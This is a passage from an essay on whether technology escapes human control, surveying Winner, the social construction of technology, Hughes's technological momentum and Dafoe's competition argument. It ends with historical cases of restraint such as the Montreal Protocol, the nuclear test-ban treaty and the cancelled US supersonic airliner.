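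Samuel assumed that people must understand a task better than the machine does before they can program it. Marvin Minsky denied this in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas* (1967). He argued that the belief that computers can do only what they are programmed to do is false and confuses form with content. A programming language has strict grammar, but a programmer can use it to write down a vague idea, run it and see what happens. As the program grows through patches and half-understood fixes, the programmer loses track of the details and begins to hope, rather than know, that it will behave as expected. Even if Samuel is right that every instruction came from a person, it doesn't follow that anyone knows what the instructions will produce together.

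### Machines or systems

Marx, Heidegger, Heisenberg, Galbraith, Mumford and Marcuse all make system-level claims, which could be true even if no machine ever selected an action for itself. Anders and Arendt also write about technology at large, but they are more concerned with what people fail to grasp or foresee than with a course nobody can change. Butler is harder to place because he predicts machines that resemble living things, but they develop through the accumulated choices of their owners, which is a system-level process.

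Wiener and Samuel disagree about whether a particular program picks its own moves and whether its maker can correct it in time. This focus on individual programs makes Wiener a closer predecessor of Harari than Ellul is. But Wiener ends his article with science as a whole, which he thought people also had trouble steering. In his account, science moves so slowly that fifty years are like a day in a person's life, and each scientist sees only a small part of what he is contributing to.

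Some sceptics count Wiener's warnings among those that came to nothing. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had already called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote that Wiener, who died in 1964, had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and that events had largely disproved his fears. But Samuel also noted that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined still did not fully exist. Wiener had warned about what learning machines might do once they ran factories and wars. They ran very few of either over the next two decades, so that period is weak evidence that he was wrong.

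## How could technology escape control without having a will?

Ellul had not explained how people who each make their own choices end up with a technology that none of them can steer. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Winner looks for an explanation. He uses the title phrase for every view on which technology is somehow out of human control. He admits that the idea is "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, because it reverses the expected relation between people and their tools. But so many level-headed writers had come to believe it that he treats the belief as a symptom and looks for its cause. He grants that this approach is one-sided and leaves out much of political life, and that similar ideas have sometimes accompanied antimodern and even fascist philosophies. He replies that the more obvious ways of discussing technology and politics had missed some important questions.

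Winner thinks people feel that technology is out of control because they expect it to behave like a hand tool. A person with a purpose picks a suitable tool, uses it and judges the result by that purpose. Modern technology seldom works like this, he argues, and he describes four ways in which the sequence breaks down, all of which the car illustrates: technological drift, the technological imperative, reverse adaptation and the loss of agency.

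### Drift

Winner takes one case from a study by Pertti Pelto. In the 1960s the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland, replaced their dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles. The machines let them do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they no longer stayed close to the animals through the winter. The reindeer went wild again, and only an organized group of snowmobiles could bring them in. The herds shrank, possibly because the stampedes strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles also cost money to buy and run. Many families had to sell their animals and eventually gave up herding, and a highly egalitarian community very quickly became unequal.

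The Skolts bought snowmobiles deliberately, but nobody chose this outcome. Winner therefore distinguishes choosing from adapting. A herder who bought one of the first machines made a choice, but one who bought a machine after the reindeer had gone wild was mostly adapting to what the neighbours had done, because herding on skis no longer worked. Ellul thought people take up a method because calculation shows it to be the most efficient. They may also take it up because other people's use of it has ruined the alternative.

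Winner calls the build-up of such consequences technological drift. Some of them could not have been foreseen, but he points out that this is true of all human action, as the ancient Greeks knew. He is more interested in consequences that people could have foreseen and did nothing to prevent, such as rising noise in cities. He calls these effects "not not intended", meaning that nothing in the original plan aimed at preventing them. People expect a new technology to do more than its makers planned. They hope for pleasant surprises and accept unpleasant ones as part of progress. Winner calls this "a voluntary determinism", because society agrees in advance to go wherever innovation leads, as long as nobody demands to know where that is.

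Ordinary democratic politics corrects drift badly because it starts too late. In the usual American theory, people who share an interest organize to defend it. But they can't do that until they know something threatens it, and by then they may be able to ask only for compensation. Winner notes that social scientists began to treat television's effects on children as a serious question only after children had been watching it for almost thirty years.

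The car spread in much the same way as the snowmobile. Families who bought early cars wanted an easier trip into town. Once enough families had one, shops could move to the outskirts and the tram lost its passengers. As a result, families who had been content without a car began to need one, though none of the families had chosen that outcome.

### The imperative

Whereas drift concerns what follows from a technology, Winner's technological imperative concerns what a technology needs in order to work. He defines technologies as structures "whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments". Some of these conditions are instrumental, because a device depends on other devices, skills and organizations. Others are economic, because somebody has to supply energy, materials and labour. A new technique can also make a resource scarce that wasn't scarce before, and Winner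 gives the example of hearts, which were not in short supply until surgeons learned to transplant them, since each person had one.

A car needs factories, repair shops, fuel and roads, and each of these requires other things in turn. Whoever wants the car to be useful must therefore provide what Winner calls the "means to the means". He quotes the historian David Landes on the same process in the industrial revolution. Textile machines created a demand for power, and so for coal and steam engines. The engines required iron, and making iron took more coal. Moving these goods required railways and steamships, which used still more iron and fuel.

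Winner acknowledges that this resembles Ellul's linking of techniques, but he states it as a conditional. If you want a result and have chosen a particular way of getting it, you must supply whatever that way requires. People can always give up the result or find another means, but dependence makes both hard. When a society runs its hospitals and heats its homes with electricity, anyone who opposes a new power station seems malicious or mad, and the practical requirement becomes a moral one. Winner compares adopting a technology to having a child, because one decision commits people to a long series of others.

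Sometimes societies adjust to a technology before it arrives. Governments that want to industrialize study industrialized countries, then reorganize work, institutions and even family ties to prepare for industry.

### Reverse adaptation

In the tool model, people choose means to suit their ends. Winner uses the term "reverse adaptation" for the opposite, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. The wish to get about becomes a wish to own a car, and the need to eat becomes a need for a refrigerator, a stove and a convenient supermarket. Each of these things depends on a network, so wanting one amounts to supporting the network behind it. Winner says he votes for everything Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, has built whenever he switches on his electric typewriter.

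Measurement has a similar effect. Winner, like The New Atlantis, uses American testing as an example. The college entrance tests were multiple choice, and an official of the testing organization reported that teachers said schools would not value writing unless the test required it. On roads, an engineer who counts vehicles per hour can show that a wider street works better, but the count leaves out people who have stopped crossing it on foot.

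The most ambitious part of the argument concerns large organizations such as manufacturers, utilities and armed services. Like Galbraith's corporations, they try to control whatever they depend on. That includes the customers, voters and officials who are supposed to tell them what to do. Winner lists five patterns:

- They control their markets by buying up suppliers, dictating prices to smaller firms or signing long contracts.
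- They gain influence over the politicians and agencies that regulate them.
- When they have finished the job they were set up to do, they look for another that suits their abilities. After the Moon landings the American space agency NASA proposed a space shuttle, journeys to Mars and colonies on asteroids.
- They use advertising to create a desire for what they are equipped to supply.
- They announce a threat or a shortage that only their own expansion can cure. Outsiders find this hard to check, because the organization holds most of the information.

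Power companies in the 1970s combined two of these. They spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning the public of an energy crisis.

Winner accepts that people feel the resulting needs, which Marcuse called false. Someone who says he must have an automatic garage door opener does feel the need. Winner objects that the need is not independent of the companies that satisfy it, so it can't serve as an outside check on them. This claim is more careful than Marcuse's because it doesn't require anyone to know what people would want if they were free. Supporting it, however, takes evidence that a company created the need rather than just noticed it, and such evidence is difficult to get.

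The road system shows how an organization can acquire an interest in growth. From 1956, the US government paid fuel taxes into a fund reserved for highways, so more driving brought in money for more roads, and more roads made driving easier. Winner still thinks a person drives the car, but the relation between car and driver is no longer the one people expect to have with a tool.

Winner also disagrees with Ellul, who expected the various technical systems to end up under a central state because only the state could coordinate them. Winner replies that organizations strong enough to manage their own regulators would also be strong enough to resist a takeover. He therefore expects power to lie with many separate systems, each making demands on the state. He does not think government by technical necessity requires a ruling class of engineers, because any sensible politician who learns that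 a city will soon run short of electricity is likely to vote for the power station.

### The loss of agency

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that people know most certainly the things they have made themselves. Winner thinks this no longer applies to technology as a whole, because millions of people built it in pieces over many years. Each specialist understands one part and takes the rest on trust. Electronics makes technology harder to understand by moving work that clerks used to do in plain sight into a machine that few people can follow.

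This kind of ignorance can leave even the person in command without control. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilize for war on two fronts. The plan required trains to cross particular bridges at fixed times, and a single army corps needed 6,010 railway cars. Later that day the Kaiser heard that Britain might keep France neutral and told General Helmuth von Moltke to stop the advance in the west. "It cannot be done," Moltke answered. Winner takes the story from the historian Barbara Tuchman, who also cites evidence that the army could have stopped.

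If she is right, the trains had not escaped human control, but the Kaiser could not tell whether Moltke's answer was true. Winner fairly says that the evidence would not have comforted the Kaiser that day. Still, an adviser who could have corrected Moltke would have restored the Kaiser's control without any change to the railways.

Complexity also spreads responsibility. At his 1961 trial in Jerusalem, Adolf Eichmann, who had organized the trains that took Jews to the death camps, presented himself as a small cog in a vast system. Lieutenant William Calley's lawyers made a similar plea for him after American soldiers massacred civilians at My Lai in Vietnam. Calley was supposedly too close to events to be at fault, while his superiors said they were too far away to know. Winner observes that this logic excuses both those who were near and those who were far away, which leaves no one to blame.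 He applies the same reasoning to Minsky's reply to Samuel about checkers programs: if programmers can't claim full credit for what an incomprehensible program does, they can't bear full responsibility for it either.

He does not accept Eichmann's excuse, but he argues that large organizations produce such excuses for everyone in them, until "the very notion of moral agency begins to dissolve". Yet the court in Jerusalem convicted Eichmann, and a court martial convicted Calley, though none convicted anyone above him. These trials suggest that courts can still find a responsible person when they look for one, but that they more easily convict the man who fired than those who gave him his orders.

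With the car, nobody has committed a crime, and blame is even harder to place. Everyone involved may have a true explanation for what they did. A commuter who spends two hours a day in traffic may say that houses near work cost too much. The developer may say that the council allowed building there, the council that it zoned the land beside the new highway, and the engineers that they planned the highway for the number of commuters they expected.

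### Technology as legislation

Nobody debated the arrangement in which that commuter lives, yet it governs the day as firmly as a law. In the last chapter of his book, Winner says that technology is a kind of legislation. It sets the conditions of people's lives as a constitution does, but citizens take no conscious part in setting them. He describes their condition as "somnambulism (rather than determinism)", which means that they can still wake from it.

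He suggests that people build technologies that non-experts can understand, that are easy to alter and that do not make their users too dependent. But he has little faith in plans for new technology while the old remains in place, so he also recommends an experiment. A group might agree to do without the car, telephone or television for a time, note what its members miss and then decide on what terms to take it back. He calls this "epistemological Luddism", after the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, although he wants people to unplug machines and learn from the result, not smash them.

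He took the idea further in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", published with essays by Baker, Brooks and colleagues (1980) in *Modern Technology*, an issue of *Daedalus*. He argued that people first decide whether to adopt a technology, and then how to design it. They have the most freedom when they first introduce it. After that, equipment, investment and habit fix the choice, and the arrangement may last for generations, like a law.

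Winner's best-known example is about two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. According to a biography of Robert Moses, the official who had them built, Moses wanted to keep out buses and the poor and black New Yorkers who might have taken them to his beach. Joerges concluded in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* that the story does not fit the facts. Winner wrote in *A Baleia e o Reator (prefácio segunda edição)*, a later preface to his book *The Whale and the Reactor*, that whatever one thinks of the bridges, they can inspire people to look for other cases. They can do that even if the story is false, but then they are no longer evidence for his thesis.

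Two other cases in the essay do not depend on Moses. In one, Cyrus McCormick II installed moulding machines costing about $500,000 at his Chicago reaper factory in the 1880s. They produced worse castings at a higher cost than the skilled workers had, and he abandoned them after three years. By then they had destroyed the workers' union, as he had intended. Ellul could hardly call this automatism, since McCormick chose the less efficient method and knew why he wanted it.

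No one seems to have plotted the effects of the tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California began developing in the late 1940s. It reduced costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the end of the decade the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner argues that agricultural research had long favoured large farms, so some people were bound to lose even though no one intended to harm them. A smaller, cheaper machine might have had a different effect.

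Design can't always make such a difference. He says an atom bomb needs a strict chain of command under any government. If power stations ran on recycled plutonium, the danger of theft would create a strong case for wiretaps and background checks. With technologies like these, the important decision is whether to have them at all. But he adds that nothing is "required" in an absolute sense, because people build and maintain these systems.

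The essay is further from Ellul than the book was. Winner defines "technology" as particular pieces or systems of hardware, not technique in Ellul's broad sense. This lets him compare two designs for the same job and ask who gains from each, while Ellul held that nobody could separate the good parts of technique from the bad. The comparison with legislation is weak because a parliament can repeal a bad law, but no single body decided to adopt the tomato harvester, and the farmers who could stop using it are the ones who benefit from it.

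### Is "autonomous" the right word?

Each of the four mechanisms depends on ordinary human choices. Families buy what suits them, voters want the electricity to stay on, managers protect their organizations and specialists attend to their own jobs. Winner sometimes obscures this by writing that a system fears extinction or decides to control its own goals. But he explains that by "system" he means equipment together with the people who run it, so those people must be making the decisions.

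Melman, who thought that men can be captives only of other men, would presumably ask who is responsible. Sometimes those people can be identified. In an example that Winner himself gives, Lockheed paid millions of dollars in bribes to foreign officials to sell its aircraft, and particular executives must have approved the payments. Winner's best answer is that new executives would inherit the same factories and the same need for orders, and would soon behave in much the same way. Researchers could check this by comparing what an organization does before and after a change of owner or government. If little changes, the position explains the organization's behavior better than the person who holds it does.

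Even then, "autonomous" would be a misleading word for technology, and "ungoverned" would be more accurate for most of Winner's examples. He traces "autonomous" to Kant, for whom a will is autonomous when it follows laws it gives itself. Technology that drifts is out of control, but it doesn't set its own direction, and the imperative binds people only while they want what the technology provides. Reverse adaptation comes closer to self-government, since an electricity company that shapes its own market and regulator does largely set its own goals. But that makes the company autonomous rather than the electricity it sells.

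Rules would be useless if technology governed itself, but they might work if it is merely ungoverned. In that case, the Skolt herders might have kept their way of life by agreeing to limit snowmobiles before the reindeer went wild, although no herder could have done so alone.

How often such efforts succeed is a factual question that Winner leaves to others. He suggests measuring how much of the US federal budget or of consumer spending goes to purposes that people chose independently, and how much goes to the demands of existing systems. His own examples include both successes and failures, so reverse adaptation is better at describing what large organizations attempt than at predicting whether they succeed. NASA got its shuttle, but its share of federal spending fell from over 4 per cent in the mid-1960s to about 1 per cent a decade later. Boeing wanted to build a supersonic airliner, but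 Congress stopped paying for it in 1971. Two years later, Congress let cities spend some of the highway money on public transport.

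## Do people and institutions shape technology instead?

Ellul held that people adopt the most efficient method automatically. In the 1980s a group of sociologists and historians studied particular inventions and found that the people involved had often disagreed about which design was best, and even about what the invention was for. They argued, in a research programme called the *social construction of technology*, that social groups, not technical logic, determine the form a technology takes.

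The programme borrowed its method from the sociology of science. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, start from the rule that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. X-rays exist, and N-rays, which a French physicist reported in 1903, do not. But a historian who says scientists accepted X-rays because they are real is using the outcome of the debate to explain that same outcome. Pinch and Bijker applied the rule to machines, arguing that "it worked better" cannot explain why a design won, because people were still deciding what counted as working.

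### The bicycle

Around 1880 the usual bicycle was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, with its pedals fixed to a huge front wheel. By the late 1890s almost every cyclist rode a "safety" bicycle, which had two wheels of similar size, a chain driving the back wheel, and air-filled tyres. Pinch and Bijker asked whose problems each design solved, whereas older histories described the change as a series of improvements.

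Pinch and Bijker divided the public into *relevant social groups*, each made up of people for whom the high-wheeled bicycle had the same meaning. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and took nerve to ride. Older men, and women, who were expected to cycle in long skirts, saw it as a machine that threw its rider over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker use the term *interpretive flexibility* to describe how the same object worked for one group and failed for another. Makers responded with tricycles, smaller high-wheelers and early safeties, and for years nobody could tell which would survive.

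The argument ends in *closure*, when the groups stop seeing a problem. In this theory, design stops because the relevant groups accept that the thing works for them, whether or not it works objectively (Klein and Kleinman, 2002, *The Social Construction of Technology*). Sometimes a maker announces that the problem is solved, as when advertisements promised "almost absolute safety" on a high-wheeled bicycle called the Facile. The air tyre won acceptance differently. John Boyd Dunlop developed it in 1888 to reduce vibration, but vibration did not bother racing cyclists, and many people found the tyre ugly and impractical. Then racers discovered that it made them faster. According to the lecture notes *The Social Construction*, the groups accepted the tyre as a way to go faster, not as a way to reduce vibration.

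Pinch and Bijker meant this to refute the idea that the best design wins on technical merit. But an article in Scientific American (1973) gives an engineering explanation for the big wheel, as a substitute for gears. When the pedals turn the wheel directly, one turn moves the bicycle forward by one circumference. A wheel 60 inches across covers almost 16 feet, about as far as a modern bicycle with a chain and two sprockets travels per turn of the pedals. Once makers could fit a good chain drive, riders no longer needed such a large wheel. The New World's *why bikes are bikes* likewise concludes that "the right design probably won".

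The two accounts are more compatible than either side suggests. The chain made it possible for a low bicycle to be fast, and makers wanted to build one because of cautious riders, even though the racers were content. But the safety bicycle with air tyres ended up both safer and faster than the high-wheeler, so the groups had little left to negotiate. The case is good evidence that social groups decide what a design must do, but weaker evidence that they could have settled on a different design. In 2002 the cycling historian Nick Clayton also challenged the factual basis of the study, and Pinch and Bijker published a reply.

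Steamboats on the Mississippi are a clearer example of a less efficient machine winning. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, recounts how Robert Fulton's company tried to run the kind of boat it used on the Hudson, with a deep hull and an efficient low-pressure engine. Local builders beat it with shallow boats and high-pressure engines that wasted fuel. Those engines were light enough for a river full of sandbars, muddy water did not foul them, and wood was cheap. Nobody could have picked the winner by comparing the engines' efficiency, although an engineer could still say that the best boat won.

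### Missile guidance

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, concluded in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) that the steady improvement in the accuracy of American ballistic missiles depended on institutions that kept paying for it, although this improvement, like that of some other technologies, seems to follow a natural path. The first intercontinental missiles, around 1960, typically missed by a mile or more, and the MX of the 1980s missed by roughly a hundred metres.

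Accuracy matters a great deal for destroying enemy missiles in hardened silos. In a standard formula, a warhead's effect on a silo is proportional to its explosive yield to the power of two-thirds, divided by the square of the miss distance. Halving the miss distance therefore helps as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. Against a city, the same improvement hardly matters. The US Air Force wanted to be able to hit silos, and this goal also gave it an argument for preferring its own missiles to the Navy's early submarine-launched ones.

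Charles Stark Draper's laboratory in Massachusetts supplied much of the guidance technology. According to Hughes's summary of MacKenzie's findings, the laboratory's engineers concentrated on accuracy because they were good at it, sometimes at the expense of reliability and cost, which other laboratories and manufacturers put first. Engineers also influenced what planners asked for. Once engineers offered better accuracy, planners could consider new targets, which gave them a reason to ask for even more accuracy.

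MacKenzie calls such a trend a self-fulfilling prophecy. Engineers and funders expect accuracy to improve, invest accordingly, and so make it improve. He compares missiles with airliners, which also navigated by gyroscopes and accelerometers. Airlines were satisfied once the error was down to about a nautical mile per hour of flight. They then paid for cheaper and more reliable instruments, and accuracy levelled off.

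The comparison with airliners makes the argument much more convincing, because the techniques are similar and the main difference is the customer. But MacKenzie leaves open how freely the military could have stopped paying. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would build accurate missiles whether or not the United States did, and laboratory directors could not remove that fear.

### Winner's reply and the constructivists' answer

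Langdon Winner attacked the programme in "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty", a conference paper published as a journal article in 1993. He complained that constructivists explain where a technology came from and then lose interest in its consequences. Such an account of the tomato harvester would end with a successful machine and leave out the people who lost their jobs.

Winner also asked who decides which groups are relevant. Researchers who look for groups that influenced a design will miss people nobody consulted and choices nobody discussed. Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, adds two further complaints from Winner's paper, that constructivists ignore the deeper cultural and economic origins of the choices they describe and any dynamics of technology itself, and that they avoid saying whether the result is good or bad.

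Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, answers that constructivists are relativists only about method. They refuse to explain a design's success by its efficiency, but they can still think some designs are better than others. Aibar accepts that groups differ in power and seldom settle on a design democratically. But if people who are not engineers have helped shape technologies, he thinks nothing in principle stops weaker groups from doing so too. He thinks these groups need practical resources more than a philosopher's advice on their values.

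This answer depends on the words "in principle." Californian farm workers could in principle have influenced the harvester, but the university was not working for them. Constructivists have since paid more attention to such exclusions. Wiebe Bijker's study of the fluorescent lamp, for example, describes how American lamp makers and power companies fought over a design that threatened to reduce electricity sales. They settled on a high-intensity lamp without involving the households and businesses that would pay for the electricity.

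Brey thinks most of Winner's objections are about what constructivists choose to study, not whether their explanations are correct. The exception is the objection about deeper causes, since an explanation that considers only the groups involved may miss what limits all of them. Brey also finds no convincing evidence that constructivist research helps weaker groups, and notes that powerful groups have also used it.

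Bijker conceded on the same point in 1995 that, after closure, groups may have invested so much in an artifact that it becomes "obdurate" and may seem to determine social development. He still attributed this effect to what people had built around the artifact.

The constructivists largely won the argument in universities, but people elsewhere seldom talk as if they had. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) observes that politicians and computer scientists commonly describe AI as a force arriving from outside society. It cites an October 2025 video in which US Senator Bernie Sanders described AI this way and then proposed a 32-hour working week. His proposal implies that people can choose how AI affects them even if they can't choose the technology itself. MacKenzie's missile example suggests why such talk can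 matter. If a trend depends on investment, it may continue partly because investors think it is inevitable.

### Technological momentum

The American historian Thomas Hughes thought both sides were right about different periods in a technology's life. Society shapes a young technical system, and the system increasingly shapes society as it grows. He called this *technological momentum*. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that he saw a system's course as the result of social pressures together with what the scientific and technical material allows. He therefore did not think the system moves by itself.

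As a system matures, it accumulates equipment that its owners have not yet paid off, engineers whose skills are of little use elsewhere, university departments that train more of them, banks that have lent money, regulators with established rules, and customers with settled habits. All the people involved have something to lose if the system changes. At the beginning there are few of them, so plans are easy to change.

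Hughes introduced the idea in 1969 with a study of the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, engineers at BASF learned to make ammonia by combining hydrogen with nitrogen under high pressure. The war brought a huge demand for explosives, and the company built another large plant at Leuna. After the war it had more of this expertise and equipment than its old markets needed, so its engineers looked for other uses for hydrogen. They made methanol and then turned to making gasoline from coal. Stranges (1984), in *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*, describes how they took over a process that made poor gasoline and whose inventor had not studied different catalysts. In 1925 and 1926 they corrected these faults and began commercial development.

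Cheap oil then ruined the market. In December 1933 I.G. Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, signed a contract in which Hitler's government guaranteed a price for the fuel. *Syntetisk bensin* notes that Hughes began his essay with the trial of the company's representatives at Nuremberg. He argued that their commitment to hydrogenation helped draw them towards the regime. Momentum can explain why the company wanted to be rescued, but not why a government that wanted fuel for rearmament came to power. It also does not excuse the managers, who could have accepted the loss.

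Hughes compared electric power systems in different cities. A power station must be large enough for the busiest hour, so it produces cheaply only if customers also use its power at other times. A company can keep the same generators working for longer by connecting trams, factories and homes, whose busiest hours differ. It can then lower its price and attract more customers. Chicago combined its electricity supply into a single system that worked this way.

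Early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electricity companies and authorities, 70 generating stations and 10 frequencies. Hughes attributed this to Parliament, not to any fault in British science or engineering. From 1882, Parliament had passed laws to keep electricity supply within local government boundaries, so that parishes and counties could regulate or buy it. The laws kept supply under local control but made electricity expensive.

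That arrangement eventually gained momentum, because every small supplier had equipment and customers to protect. Parliament overcame this momentum with a 1926 law that created the Central Electricity Board, which built a national grid and standardized the frequency. The change also required public borrowing and the replacement of a great deal of working machinery.

In a 1994 essay, Hughes drew a similar lesson from American cars. Manufacturers had long resisted making smaller, cleaner ones. After the 1973 oil embargo, drivers began to buy compact imports, environmentalists gained public support, and in 1975 Congress ordered the industry to double the average fuel economy of new cars within ten years. Hughes concluded that a mature system can change direction when several of its parts come under pressure at the same time. The pressure changed the kind of cars Americans drove, but they remained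 about as dependent on cars as before.

Sovacool, Lovell and Ting's *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* adds the three phases in its title to Hughes's sequence, so momentum is no longer the last stage. This correction is useful, but it makes a weakness in the concept of momentum more obvious. Historians can say that a system had momentum if it resisted reform, and that somebody broke that momentum if it gave way. To predict the outcome, they would have to estimate the momentum beforehand, for example from unpaid debt and the number of specialized jobs.

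### Competition between societies

In "Do Machines Make History?" (1967), the economist Heilbroner separated technological determinism into two claims: that technology develops in a fixed sequence, and that it imposes a particular form on society. Constructivists often dismiss the two as if they were one. Heilbroner defended a moderate version of both, but thought technology had the most power under a form of capitalism that encouraged invention and had few ways to control it.

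The political scientist Bruce Bimber later distinguished three theories that are called technological determinism. In the strict theory, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology determine what comes next, whatever people want. In the second, the cause is a society that has come to value efficiency above everything else, which is close to Ellul's view. The third concerns unintended consequences, as in Winner's technological drift. Bimber thought only the strict theory deserved the name, because the others depend on people's values or their ignorance.

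Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later worked on the governance of AI, defended part of the thesis in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He suggested that the two camps disagree partly because they study different scales. A historian who studies a few workshops over ten years sees people arguing and making choices, while one who compares whole societies over several centuries sees most of them acquire similar technologies. For example, Europe's electricity alternates at 50 cycles a second and most of North America's at 60. Both regions have prospered, but no industrial country has done without electricity.

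Dafoe explains the large-scale pattern by military and economic competition. Suppose a new way of organizing factories or armies makes a society richer or stronger. Every government is free to reject it, but those that adopt it can conquer the others, outproduce them or attract their trade. Some societies disappear, some copy the winners, and some adopt the method early because they foresee the danger. Eventually the method is almost everywhere, even if most people would have preferred a world without it.

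Heisenberg had already pointed to this kind of rivalry. Dafoe's fuller version restores the claim that technology as a whole can follow a predictable direction that no single society can change. It does not restore Ellul's claim that technique is independent of politics and economics, because in Dafoe's version politics and economics select the technologies. It also does not imply that any particular design, such as the safety bicycle, was inevitable.

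The result also holds only if competition is severe enough to punish societies that abstain, the technology gives a real advantage in that competition, and no agreement or higher authority can hold all the rivals back. The process also takes time. A country that produces 1 per cent of the world's output and grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else would need about 460 years to reach half of the total. With a lead of three points, it would need about 150. The process is much faster when governments copy a rival before it overtakes them, but small advantages may still have no visible effect within a lifetime.

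Historians who use the theory must also say in advance what counts as an advantage. If they call a technology advantageous because it spread, their explanation is circular, as the older histories of the bicycle were. Missiles seem to meet the theory's conditions better than most technologies, because the two governments feared each other and no higher authority governed them. Even for missiles, the theory is little help in predicting when rivals will agree to limits.

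### Steering early and late

These positions give different advice to someone who wants to redirect a technology.

| Position | Attempt while the technology is young | Attempt when it is established |
|---|---|---|
| Ellul's autonomous technique | Fails in the end, because people adopt the efficient method anyway | Fails in the end, though a government may cause delay |
| Winner's account | Has the best chance, if people ask what the technology will require | Is difficult, because needs and organizations have grown up around it |
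| Social construction | Can succeed if a group has enough influence over the design | Can also succeed, with more work |
| Technological momentum | Is cheap and often effective | Succeeds mainly when several parts of the system come under pressure together |
| Competition | Fails if it costs a society an important advantage, unless its rivals accept the same limit | Fails under the same condition, and becomes easier if rivalry weakens |

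Constructivists are the most optimistic about late attempts to change a technology. Aibar says no moment is better than any other for democratic control, because people can always reopen a settled design. Paul Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (1993) questions on similar grounds whether bicycle design ever became as stable as Pinch and Bijker had said. But a new kind of bicycle does not require new roads, whereas replacing London's electricity supply, though also possible, took an act of Parliament.

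Trying to change a technology early raises a different problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is easy to change, people do not yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it has become expensive. This is a reason not to rely on early action alone, even if Hughes is right that early changes are the easiest to make.

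Hughes and Dafoe disagree most clearly about a young technology that promises a large military or economic advantage. Hughes's theory implies that people can still redirect it, because few jobs and little capital depend on it. Dafoe's implies that they will fail to redirect it unless their rivals join them. If a technology is old and gives no such advantage, Hughes's theory of momentum predicts strong resistance to change, while Dafoe's account of competition gives no reason to expect any.

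## Have technologies in fact escaped human control?

Hughes and Dafoe both allow that people can sometimes stop or redirect a technology, so historians can check how often anyone has done so. But "nobody controls it" can mean that people are unable to stop a technology, that they could easily stop it but don't, or that stopping it would require a sacrifice they will never make.

Writers on autonomous technology differ in which of these they assert. Heidegger thought that nobody could stop technological advance. Ellul came close to that view, though he accepted that a government could halt a technology temporarily. Winner's technological drift is more like the dripping tap. His technological imperative, Hughes's momentum and Dafoe's account of competition all concern what people would have to give up to stop. In Dafoe's account, what each country would give up depends on what its rivals do.

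A single case in which people permanently gave up a useful technology would refute the claim that nobody can, but not the claim about what people lose by doing so, because they may give up only technologies they can easily do without.

### Treaties that worked, at least in part

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a hard test of whether people can control a technology, because refrigerators and spray cans worldwide contained them before anyone suspected harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which screens out ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. On 16 September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, one of the few treaties that every country has ratified, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025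 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). Countries have since phased out almost 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to The Week's *What healing of the ozone layer means for climate crisis*. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* reports that ozone should return to 1980 levels in 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

The success had side effects that Ellul would have recognized. Manufacturers replaced CFCs with HCFCs and then with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to add the Kigali Amendment in 2016 to cut HFCs too (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026). The protocol also exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, on the assumption that only about 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone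 Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that these leaks are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the leaks and space debris could together delay it by up to a decade.

Governments also ended nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning them in 1963, when fallout was turning up in milk and children's teeth. France stopped in 1974 and China in 1980. But testing moved underground, where the nuclear powers carried out more than a thousand further explosions. The treaty did a great deal for public health but much less to slow weapons development.

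The number of warheads later fell by more than four-fifths, from about 70,000 in 1986 to an estimated 12,187 in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). The total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that the total shrank slightly during 2025 while the stockpile available for use grew from 9,614 to 9,745. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Governments have been able to reduce their arsenals, but only South Africa has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up.

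### Refusals without a treaty

In March 1971 the US Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner, after opponents had complained about its noise, cost and effect on the atmosphere. Two years later the US government banned civil supersonic flight over land. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only fourteen entered airline service. Congress stopped an American project that had powerful backers, but Concorde's record suggests that Boeing's airliner would have lost money anyway, so the sacrifice was probably small. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land.

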